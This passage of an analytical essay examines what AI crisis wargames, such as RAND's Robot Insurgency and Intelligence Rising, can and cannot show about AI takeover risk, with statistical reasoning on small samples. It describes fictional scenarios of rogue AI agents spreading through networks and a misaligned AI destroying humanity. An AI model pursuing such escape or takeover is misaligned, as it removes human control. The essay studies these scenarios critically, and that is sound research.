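This is a serious doubt, because a person plays the AI. When that player says the AI has persuaded a senator, either the facilitator rules on it or the other players go along with it. Informed people disagree widely about what the ruling should be. At the conference where Mowshowitz played, some people thought humans were already close to the limits of persuasion, which he found absurd. A facilitator who shared their view would run a game in which AIs seldom took over by persuasion, and one who agreed with Mowshowitz would run a very different game, but neither game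 would be evidence about who was right.

Another participant in the discussion questioned why the game seemed to have only a few separate AIs, when there could be thousands or millions with different goals if users give each copy of a model its own instructions. The reply was that a handful of companies own most of the computing power. One company's AIs made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point, and the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. A few large groups are easier to play than millions of small ones. But anyone who expects power to be spread more evenly has a reason to discount the result, since a rogue AI would then face many more rivals.

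### What officials asked for in Robot Insurgency

Players can change the course of events in the AI Futures exercise but not in Robot Insurgency, where they learn about the rogue agents in the second turn whatever they advised in the first. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The runs can show what the players believe, disagree about and wish they had, but they don't test whether agents could escape.

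How far this applies to officials depends on who played. According to Smith and colleagues' figures, the four runs had fifty seats in total. Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) took seven, other current or former government staff took ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the remaining 33. All eleven players in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one of the twelve in the third had, and nine of that run's players were junior analysts. Many invitations went to officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or who had shown an interest in it. Officials who had never thought about AI might have asked for different things, or doubted the premise throughout the two hours.

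The main finding was that the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for pre-empting China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought they quickly needed China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

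The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, which ensured that the players would worry about attribution. The players worked out for themselves that the possible responses would conflict, as they would in a real crisis for the same reasons. This led them to look for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

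Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, ways to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, and backups for critical infrastructure. The agreement carries more weight because the groups were so different, with eleven government veterans in one and mostly junior analysts in another. But some of these requests were prompted, because the designers gave players courses of action from their fictional staff. RAND's notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, and its analysts then decided which issues had mattered most. A request in the final report may therefore be something a former deputy secretary demanded or something an analyst inferred from an argument.

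Some of the findings result from choices in the script. The rogue AI does not communicate, and the players said they needed a better understanding of what such an AI might want. If it had communicated, they might have asked for a negotiator. Many players also thought it might be "nearly impossible to respond effectively" to a rogue AI, which Smith and colleagues attribute to how far the agents had spread through the world's computer systems in the scenario. If the designers had confined the agents to three data centres, the players might have been much more optimistic. Someone who quotes the players' pessimism without the reason for it presents a feature of the script as an expert assessment of rogue AI.

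RAND's researchers plan to wait for "a sufficiently large number of runs" of a scenario before they judge which policies are best. The four runs were not exact repetitions, because the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. In later runs, they may give the players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or have critical infrastructure start out better protected. This would be more informative than repeating the original scenario, because they could see whether the players' advice changed when one input did.

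The story is set in late 2025 and early 2026. No such attack happened in those months, but RAND had never predicted that one would.

The method has since spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on "Day After" exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members. Exercises with officials in every seat are a better guide to what officials would ask for than a run with one official and eleven analysts.

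The table sets out who or what decides the main elements of the two games.

| | AI Futures exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | The start in April 2027, the superhuman coder, the stolen weights, the pace of AI progress, and role instructions such as "a cautious China" | The attack and its 26 deaths, the unknown attacker in turn one, the silent rogue agents in turn two, and the staff's courses of action |
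| **Left to chance** | The AI's starting values, and some contested events, such as the power struggle in Mowshowitz's run | Nothing |
| **Left to players** | Deals, pauses, attacks and the AI's plans, though the facilitator rules on whether they work | Whom to blame, what to advise the president, and which capabilities and plans to ask for |

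## From counting game outcomes to estimating a probability

Suppose the organisers of the invented game play it ten times, with new players each time, and the AI takes over in six of the runs. Before concluding that there is a 60% chance of an AI takeover, they would need an estimate of how often the AI would win over a very long series of runs, a reason to think that the real world would behave like the game from the same starting point, and a probability for that starting point.

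### Six takeovers in ten runs

A fair coin quite often lands heads six times out of ten. Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the true value is the share of takeovers that the organisers would approach if they played the same game forever. A formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson works fairly well for small samples:

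(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 6 takeovers in 10 runs, the interval is about 31% to 83%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the AI wins more often than it loses. With 60 takeovers in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but in AI crisis games they often aren't. If one facilitator runs all ten sessions and believes that a shutdown always comes too late, that belief may determine every outcome. A rough correction is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per facilitator and r is the correlation between runs with the same facilitator. With two facilitators, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the ten runs provide only about as much information as 3.3 independent runs,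 and the interval widens to between 18% and 91%.

A simple rule also covers events that never happen in any run. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 3/n serves as an upper limit on p. If nobody telephones Beijing in 30 runs, the probability of a call in any one run could still be as high as about 10%. For ten runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% (the exact figure is 26%).

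Adding up results from different games is worse than adding up runs of one game. Rubel describes a military organisation that did this and gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and because organisers tend to invite the same experts to game after game, one person's opinion could look like a repeated result. Events that look the same may also have different causes. In Rubel's example, a type of ship sinks in two games, but one game tested how well the ship could defend itself, while in the other the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how the command system handled the reports. He recommends collecting the different problems that games reveal and ignoring how often each one occurs. RAND's hundreds of "Day After" runs cover many scenarios, so they are not a sample of several hundred from one game.

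### What has to match the world

With a thousand independent runs and 600 takeovers, the interval would be about 57% to 63%. This is a precise result about these players under these rules. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeating a biased game to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a very precise but wrong weight.

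*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two American air-to-air missiles that performed much worse in the Vietnam War than in testing. In operational tests before the war, one hit its target 71% of the time and the other 65%. The Americans trusted these figures enough to design the F-4 fighter without a gun. In combat the kill rates were 9% and 15%, and the air force had to add guns. The tests used the actual missiles, so they resembled combat far more closely than an AI crisis game resembles an AI takeover.

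A 60% frequency in the game can be applied to the world only if the game matches the world in whatever decides the outcome. In the invented game, that includes at least the AI's abilities and goals, how long a shutdown takes, and the chance that each side's moves succeed. The people playing the president's team must also delay about as often as a real team would, with similar information, advisers and fear of the consequences. Other details can be wrong without affecting the estimate. The president's name, for example, doesn't matter unless it changes how someone plays the role.

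Some mismatches are predictable. Rubel says players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in a real war, because no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest, and there is no "tomorrow" after the last move. This aggression could make takeover less common in the game than in the world, or more common if players direct it at other governments. Adler noticed another mismatch, between a human player's plans and a superintelligence's. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so 60% could be too high or too low.

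League and Dawson found that a single change to the rules could affect whether AI models used nuclear weapons in a crisis game. They had the models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. In the first version, both sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne, players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson suspect that the players' goals explain the difference between the studies, but their games also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't tell which feature mattered.

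How much of a game has to match reality also depends on the question. In *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) distinguishes military decisions, which depend mainly on facts about armed forces, from political ones, such as whether to start or escalate a war. A leader making a political decision may weigh the economy, allies, public opinion and many other factors, any of which might be decisive. A game can therefore be good enough to study missile stocks but a poor guide to whether anyone would fire the missiles. The most important decisions in AI crisis games are mostly political, such as whether to shut down a company's computers or whether to trust Beijing.

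Heath also objects to the common practice of adding a crisis to today's world, much as Jones recommended at RAND in 1964. One incident doesn't remove the reasons why the United States and China are not at war. He would model the scenario on countries that did go to war, whose relations had usually been hostile for years. This could improve how an AI crisis game portrays governments, but not how it portrays the rogue AI, because there has been no AI takeover to use as a model.

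### The chance of the premises

Suppose the organisers somehow establish that the 60% does carry over. Call the scenario S and loss of control L. The 60% is then P(L|S), the conditional probability of losing control given that the scenario comes about. The overall probability is:

P(L) = P(S) × P(L|S) + P(not S) × P(L|not S)

If the scenario has a 10% chance, it contributes 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, to the total risk. The rest of the formula covers the other 90% of possible futures, in which AI might improve more slowly or start with better goals. The total is 6.9% if the chance of losing control in those futures is 1%, and 24% if it is 20%. The runs contain no evidence about which is right, because they all began inside the scenario. Giving 6% as the total risk assumes that there is no other route to losing control.

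The formula also helps show what is worth finding out. If P(L|S) could be anywhere between 31% and 83%, the scenario contributes between 3.1 and 8.3 percentage points when P(S) is 10%. But if informed people put P(S) anywhere between 2% and 50%, the contribution ranges from 1.2 to 30 points when P(L|S) is 60%. In that case, another ninety runs would reduce the uncertainty about P(L|S), which is the smaller of the two.

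P(S) is usually itself a product of several probabilities. Someone might give a 50% chance that AI automates its own research by a certain date, a 50% chance that a rival then steals the system, and a 40% chance that the system has bad goals if both happen. That comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. Each detail the designers add makes the scenario less probable, unless that detail is certain.

War games have the same limit. The CSIS game, as Breaking Defense (2022) described it, starts after China has committed to invading Taiwan and the United States has decided to intervene. Cancian and colleagues point out that modelling an invasion doesn't mean one is probable, and that China might choose a blockade instead. The invasion game can't show how a blockade would go, so CSIS built another game for that and ran it 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*.

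### How far a run should move an estimate

Most people who hear about a game already have some opinion about the risk. Bayes' rule describes how far the result should change it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that we live in a high-risk world, where people will probably lose control of AI, and an 80% chance that we live in a low-risk one. Their odds of a high-risk world are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After observing a run of the game, they multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result in the high-risk world divided by its probability in the low-risk world. If the run ends in a takeover, and takeovers would occur in 66% of runs in the high-risk world and 60% in the low-risk one, the ratio is 1.1. The new odds are 0.275, and the probability of a high-risk world becomes 0.275 ÷ 1.275, or about 22%. If the figures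 were 60% and 20%, the ratio would be 3, the new odds 0.75, and the probability about 43%.

For most outcomes of AI crisis games, the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.1 than to 3, because the real danger of AI can affect a game only through what the people in the room know. If a die roll makes the game's AI misaligned on four faces out of six, the odds are the same however dangerous real AI is, so the ratio is exactly 1. The same is true of anything in the script and of any ruling the facilitator would have made either way.

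A ratio of 3 is possible if the players bring real knowledge to the game. Someone from an AI company might reveal that its staff couldn't shut down its system in less than a week, and such an admission might be much more probable in a high-risk world. But the evidence would then be the admission itself, which would be just as strong if the humans won the game. Anyone who heard only that the AI took over would miss it.

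Small ratios can combine into a larger one, but only if each run adds independent information. Ten such runs with a ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 2.6, which would raise the 20% to 39%. If the same facilitator's opinion produced all ten takeovers, multiplying the ratios counts that opinion ten times.

The best reason to change an estimate after a game is that the game revealed a path the estimate had left out, regardless of how often that path came up in play. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI takeover at 0.1% because they thought people would always switch the AI off. In one run, they see a government argue until it is too late to do so. After asking a few people who have worked in the White House, they decide there is a 2% chance of a takeover happening this way. Their total should rise to about 2.1%, 21 times their original estimate.

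Bayes' rule does not strictly describe this correction, because it assumes that a person has listed all the possibilities in advance. The run has exposed one that was missing, as Schelling said games could. The correction matters much less to someone who already thinks the risk is high. If their estimate was 30%, adding an independent 2% path raises it to 1 − 0.70 × 0.98, or 31.4%. If the 30% already included an allowance for paths that nobody had thought of, it may not need to change. In each case, the 2% comes from the inquiries after the game. A newly found obstacle, such as misaligned AIs that are afraid to build successors, could lower the total in the same way.

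### Can a wargame predict anything?

Wargamers have long argued about this. Rubel thinks a wargame "can never be truly predictive" because war depends on thousands of small events that no commander controls. He calls the knowledge it yields "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects.

Rubel thinks that how much a game's outcome means depends on how the game is adjudicated. In what he calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules settle every movement and battle. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the result to look for its causes. In a freely assessed game, the umpires decide, and they sometimes steer play towards a situation that the sponsor wants to examine. Such a game may expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel says people can't use it to see "who would win". AI crisis games with a facilitator are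 mostly freely assessed. By his standard, the six takeovers in ten runs would not show that the AI tends to win, and neither would the same rate over a thousand runs.

Rubel is also wary of dice. In a board game at the US Naval War College, a small fleet destroyed a larger one by scoring five hits in a row. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the probability of all five was 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. Some designers say that dice represent everything the rules leave out. Rubel replies that the real factors are probably far less likely to line up that way than the dice are. If organisers ran the game a thousand times, they could see that the result was a fluke, but they can't see that from a single run.

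Rubel's best example is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. A lucky roll let American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, and the umpires put it back into play. Rubel defends the umpires because bombers of that type had rarely hit ships, though historians have often cited the decision as proof of Japanese arrogance. He thinks the planners' real mistake was ignoring someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet, as they later did. That question was therefore the most valuable product of the rehearsal, and a count of sunken carriers would not have included it.

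In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) examined a sample of declassified professional games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors in them. He infers that today's games about future conflicts have similar flaws, which should reduce confidence in their predictions. He still considers such games invaluable for preparing decision-makers.

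Curry's inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show which way a particular game is wrong. Finding that out requires a real event to compare the game with. As an essay in War on the Rocks notes, there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe, and there have been no AI takeovers either.

### The invasion of Taiwan, 24 times

Cancian and colleagues are more confident than Rubel. They argue that policymakers can reasonably base judgments on the range of results from a game with evidence-based rules and many runs, though they don't claim to predict the future with certainty. Their game had more than 2,500 counters and a 70-page rulebook for umpires. Some rules came from past operations, such as the landings in Normandy and the Falklands, and others from data on how weapons perform. The same rules applied in all 24 runs, which left far less to judgment than an AI crisis game does.

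The defenders kept Taiwan autonomous in most scenarios. The share of the 24 runs in which they succeeded is not a probability, because the team deliberately included optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. With more pessimistic ones, China would have won more often. The team ran the "base scenario", which combined the assumptions it thought most likely, only three times. Two of those runs ended in a clear Chinese defeat and one in a stalemate that was going against China. With no Chinese victories in three runs, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the probability of a Chinese victory at 100%, which is useless, and the exact calculation puts it at 63%.

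So the count can't justify the conclusion that an invasion would probably fail. How the invasion failed is better evidence. In all three runs, the defenders destroyed at least 90% of China's amphibious fleet, which left the troops ashore with too few supplies to advance. This follows from rules that readers can check, about how fast ships unload and how many missiles hit them. In the base scenario, only 6% to 7% of anti-ship cruise missiles hit their targets. In real attacks since 1967 on alert ships that defended themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. Cancian and colleagues therefore included a variation in which 25% hit. The higher hit rate hurts China more because it has more ships exposed.

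Their main result is that China is unlikely to succeed in 2026 if Taiwan resists and the United States joins within days with its full capabilities, can use its bases in Japan, and has enough long-range anti-ship missiles. This is a defensible level 4 claim. Because the conditions are explicit, a critic who doubts that Japan would allow the use of the bases knows exactly which part of the argument to reject.

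### Comparing runs with each other

Another way to improve a game is to turn it into an experiment. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. They randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither. Each team wrote a response plan. There was no opposing team and no adjudication, so no facilitator's ruling could affect the results.

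In the first and milder scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of nuclear use is about 2.6% for teams like these. In the second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike, and 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. The rate was 21% among teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable to one, 11% among teams that had the weapon and were vulnerable, and zero among the rest.

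Vulnerability alone seems to have made players more careful, although many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first. Having the cyber weapon made players bolder, and many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. But the groups were small. If they were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, the chance of that would be about (1/2)⁹, or one in 512. The gap between 21% and 11%, however, is only about six teams against three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by luck about half the time.

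The 9% is not the probability of nuclear war in such a crisis, because the players knew that nobody would die, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. The comparison between groups is more reliable because these distortions affected more than one group. If players were twice as ready to use nuclear weapons as real cabinets are, the real rates would be about 10%, 5% and zero. The game's rates would then be badly wrong, but the cyber weapon would still explain the difference between the groups.

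A comparison can still mislead if a distortion affects one group more than another. The players put a lot of trust in the cyber weapon. Real ministers would have experts to tell them how often such weapons fail, so they might trust it less, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The groups were also less distinct than the design intended, because about 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario.

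CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used the same approach to study AI. In early 2023, players with at least ten years of national security experience took part in crisis games designed as a randomised trial. They received different information about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. This is evidence against a large effect on such players, but a small one could have gone undetected.

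Organisers of AI crisis games could test a hotline to Beijing by giving it to half the groups at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in takeovers from 60% to 40% of runs, they would need about 97 runs with the hotline and 97 without. With eight players and four hours per run, as in the smallest AI Futures sessions, this would take more than 6,000 hours of players' time.

AI players would be much cheaper. League and Dawson want to use a few hundred runs of one model to find out whether goals or menus cause escalation. But they agree that games between AI models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. In their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. An AI president that follows the history books like that would be a poor substitute for a human one. An AI model might be better suited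 to playing the AI, since it is at least an AI itself, although today's models may behave quite differently from the more capable system in the game.

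## How the Intelligence Rising paper moves from 43 games to policy advice

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on were workshops, courses and conference sessions, not experiments with comparison groups. Nobody changed one rule at a time to see what difference it made. The paper still ends with recommendations for governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues posted a first version in October 2024, and the journal *Futures* published the final version in February 2025.

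### Three people's memories of 43 games

The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had all helped to design the game, facilitated them, sometimes together. They wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator. Facilitators had a form for recording the main events after each game and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They filled it in for 17 of the 43 games.

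To prepare the paper, each facilitator reviewed their own forms and listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines recur, and how their own views had changed. The three then grouped the answers in a discussion led by Saeri. The findings are therefore what three colleagues remembered and agreed on, with hardly any counts. "In quite a few games" could mean six games or twenty, and 26 of the 43 games had no form to check it against.

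At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The other groups included students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, but the list of groups has no category for government bodies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players' expertise made the games more realistic, which may be true of the company roles. But with these backgrounds, many players probably already shared the facilitators' view of AI.

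Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the facilitators, having designed the game, were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that the facilitators' reflections are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. They also describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. Whether an attack happens in six games or twenty matters a good deal for advice about war but hardly at all for teaching.

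### The last roll of the dice

Most games end with at least one team developing what the designers call radically transformative AI, the top level of the game's technology tree. A dice roll then usually determines whether the system is safe. If several teams develop it in the final turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending.

Under this rule, each additional system lowers the chance of a good ending. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe. With one team the ending is good 70% of the time, and with three teams it is good 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. Real systems might not fail independently. If rival companies all used the same safety method, and it either worked for everyone or for nobody, three systems would be no riskier than one. The designers assumed independence when they chose separate rolls, but whether the world is closer to that case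 is an important question.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that humanity's survival nearly always comes down to a dice roll, which they call "something that we should all find unacceptable". The dice roll is part of the game, included because the designers needed some way to represent their ignorance, but the judgment that it is unacceptable is about the world. The real danger might be much larger or much smaller than the one in the game, so a reader can share the indignation without having learned anything about the size of the risk.

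### From "quite a few games" to a likely attack

The attacks by "bad losers" show how a finding about a game can become a larger claim about the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in their table of recurring storylines that "in quite a few games" the team or bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from finishing its AI. This is a rough level 3 claim, about how often something happens in the game. In their reflections, they worry that states that are behind "could launch risky and potentially catastrophic attacks", which is a level 2 claim, about what is possible in the world. They base this worry on their observations that the runner-up "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks".

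That last claim is level 4 because it is about how governments would probably feel if there were a race. But the facilitators observed players, not governments. The change of subject is easy to miss because "runner-up" can describe either a team at a table or a nuclear power.

The Intelligence Rising paper has an argument that doesn't depend on the games. Without a treaty that protects its independence, a state might see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence, and states have gone to war over lesser threats. In the games, people playing governments found this reasoning persuasive, but they also had reasons to attack that no government has.

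According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, a team wins by safely developing the most advanced AI, or by keeping one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if someone develops an unsafe system or if global stability falls to zero. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together by holding back. A team in second place in the last round can therefore attack, at some risk to stability, or let another team win, and it won't have to deal with the aftermath of an attack because the game ends there.

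The players and facilitator of one online game later published their recollections of it. The United States and China had signed a US-led agreement to stop most research on more capable AI. Alphabet broke it openly, because its player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. China answered with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. China's player recalled considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. In a list of storylines, this would appear as one more attack on the front-runner, even though it depended on a misunderstood rule and a facilitator's remark.

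Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". A few lines later, they call such security failures "one of the most likely catalysts" for a slide into conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. The second statement is no longer about the games, which makes it a level 4 claim.

Calling theft the most likely trigger for war only compares it with other triggers, but readers may take it to mean that such a war is likely. If 1% of AI races ended in war and theft set off 40% of those wars, theft could easily be the most likely trigger, yet only one race in 250 would end in a war that began with theft. In the games, players used nuclear weapons only a few times.

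### A change of president

Every two turns, or four years of game time, a dice roll adjusted for circumstances decides a US election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president is usually very disruptive and tends "to end badly for the world", because other countries can no longer rely on American agreements. This level 3 claim also depends heavily on how the players imagine a Republican president. About half the games took place in the UK and seven in the United States. The facilitators found that even American players weren't good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

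In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that a new government in Washington can greatly change the conditions of the race, and added that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". All 43 games had ended before the 2024 election, so the players were not copying the events he had in mind. But "disruptive" is a vague prediction, and nobody had said in advance what would show it was wrong. Any evidence that he was right about American policy in 2025 comes from what the administration did. If he was right, the similar results in the games make them at most somewhat more credible.

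### Do good futures require coordination?

Under "Recommendations for practice", Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that positive futures "almost always require coordination between actors" who have strong incentives to compete, and that this applies to companies as well as nations. In 2020, Avin and colleagues had found only that cooperation on safety was "often necessary" for all the players to achieve a good outcome. The later paper changes "often" to "almost always" and omits the players. Because the claim is no longer tied to a game or to stated premises, it belongs at level 5.

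Even as a summary of the games, the statement that good endings almost always involved coordination is incomplete. To judge whether coordination helped, a policymaker also needs to know how common it was in the games that ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of the 43 games ended well and that the teams had coordinated in 7 of those 8. If they had also coordinated in 30 of the 35 games that ended badly, coordination would have made almost no difference, since 19% of the games with it ended well (7 of 37), compared with 17% of the games without it (1 of 6).

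The games support the advice to coordinate better for firm agreements than for cooperation in general, though this support comes from a small number of games. Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly occurred in only a few games, so they can't have been common in the games that ended badly. Looser arrangements, such as a joint industry body on safety, tended to appear by the middle of a game, and many of those games must still have ended badly.

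Those agreements often broke down, again partly because of a rule. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether it will comply or try to defect. Real governments also have chances to cheat, but no facilitator prompts each of them to decide. If four teams each had a 20% chance of defecting, at least one would do so in 59% of games (1 − 0.8⁴). "Usually there is at least one defection" is therefore compatible with most teams keeping their word.

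### Companies that outrun governments

One of the five insights the facilitators most want policymakers to hear is that states and the public "will constantly be catching up" with AI's effects unless they regulate its pace or invest in foresight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that, if governments don't act early, "companies will race ahead and generate concerns which states then need to deal with". They then report that in most games, companies advance faster than governments can plan.

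This is largely circular, because the designers built the game so that the companies get ahead if the government teams do nothing. Other rules have a similar effect. Each team has two policy actions per turn, and a turn covers two years, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan can take no policy action on AI until the next turn. Research doesn't use up those actions. According to the slides, every team must assign all its AI researchers each turn, though it can assign them to safety.

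The word "unless" means that the outcome depends partly on what the players decide. Government teams could have acted early, but mostly they didn't. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating large numbers of jobs. The facilitators also noticed that players who took strong action on safety early in the game sometimes turned to other goals later. The players' behavior is a little worrying, but many of them were students or AI specialists who had perhaps half an hour to think of a policy, whereas a real ministry has staff and two years to develop one.

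The claim about the world may well be true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues support it with the history of cars, where regulation took about a century to bring deaths under control, and of social media, which went unregulated for more than a decade. That history would be equally strong evidence if nobody had ever played the game. They also don't treat the outcome as inevitable, and their recommendations end with the sentence "There is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow."

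### Nobody delayed deployment

Another finding owes much less to the design. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy its most advanced AI the choice of waiting. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. No rule required this, and many of the players came from circles where people worry about AI safety, so one might have expected at least a few to wait. (Some games did include a pause, but it came earlier, before anyone had such a system.)

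With no delays in roughly 43 games, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 7% on the chance of a delay. The true limit is higher, because the facilitators didn't make the offer in every game and the games were not independent. The same three facilitators ran them all and compared notes, and the players came from overlapping circles. If outcomes under the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2, the 43 games would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the limit would be about 26%. The offer also goes only to a team that has already raced to the end, and cautious teams may never have got that far.

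The victory conditions may explain a good part of the result. A team that waits in the last round can't win by developing AI, while a team that deploys wins if the system turns out to be safe. A player who only wants to win should therefore deploy even if the system has only a 10% chance of being safe.

The calculation is different for a player who wants humanity to survive. Suppose a rival is also about to deploy, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. Because each system gets a separate roll, humanity's chance of survival is 70% if only the rival deploys and 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if both do, so waiting is better for humanity. Deploying makes sense only if it would stop the rival, or if the player thinks the rival's victory would be terrible too.

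The American player in the online game felt this pull. They had favoured cooperation early on because they liked the idea, and noted that the game gave them no incentive for it. Later they were disturbed by how easily they gave up on cooperating for a slim chance of winning, and they wanted a version that everyone could win together. That version would be a good test, because it would be much more alarming if teams still refused to wait when waiting could win them the game.

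In the same online game, China came close to being an exception. After beating its rivals, it spent years checking its system's safety before fully deploying it. If this game is one of the 43, the facilitators evidently didn't count that as a delay over imminent concerns. Either way, it suggests that players might wait once nobody can overtake them.

A later game in Paris, which TIME attended, fits the main pattern. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, warned the players that catastrophe was a matter of "when, not if" because they were spending nothing on safety that turn. One team eventually deployed a system that it wasn't sure was safe, and the AI wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. The ending was narrated, but the team itself chose to deploy the system after the warning.

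This suggests that, outside the game too, knowing about AI risk is not enough to make people hold back when they are racing. It doesn't show that a company would never delay, because real directors have lawyers, customers and families to consider and, unlike players, expect to live with the consequences of their decisions.

### A pace that proved right

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to take seriously the possibility of faster progress than they expected, and a shorter timeline also kept the politics familiar. In 2020, Avin and colleagues called this assumption "in no way certain" and said they stressed this uncertainty in every debrief. By 2024, to the designers' "chagrin", the faster pace had proved more accurate than their own forecasts.

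They deserve credit for this, because many experts and professional forecasters had expected slower progress. A player who dismissed the game in 2020 because AI moved too quickly in it was making a mistake. The success also makes one of the game's premises more believable, which is relevant to the step from level 4 to level 5.

The game's accuracy about the pace of AI does little to support its other findings. The pace was an input, so getting it right is not evidence that the players behaved like governments or that the rulings on war were realistic. The designers got it right by departing from their best guess, whereas facilitators mostly had to rely on their best guesses about war, treaties and elections. This episode is hardly a reason to trust those guesses more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the game focused on big companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft while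 small startups were producing the most innovative technology, and that it did not specifically anticipate ChatGPT.

Better evidence would have to come from people outside the original team or from more systematic data. CSER says players fill in surveys before and after the game, and its page still lists the resulting publications as forthcoming. Such surveys can show whether the game changes what players believe, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

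Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the results. In 2026, a team that built a simulation in which language models play four AI companies reported behaviour similar to that in Intelligence Rising, including destabilising races and a concentration of power among the companies with the most computing power. This is limited independent confirmation, because the team set each company's starting computing power, so some of the concentration was there before play began. The simulation also ran for only three turns, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about AI races.

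## How citations and headlines turn game results into forecasts

Far more people read about AI crisis games than play them, and most of them read a summary by someone who wasn't there. Writers of these summaries can leave out a condition in the original or turn a pattern in a game into a prediction. Some summaries avoid these errors, and a handful of examples can't show whether most do.

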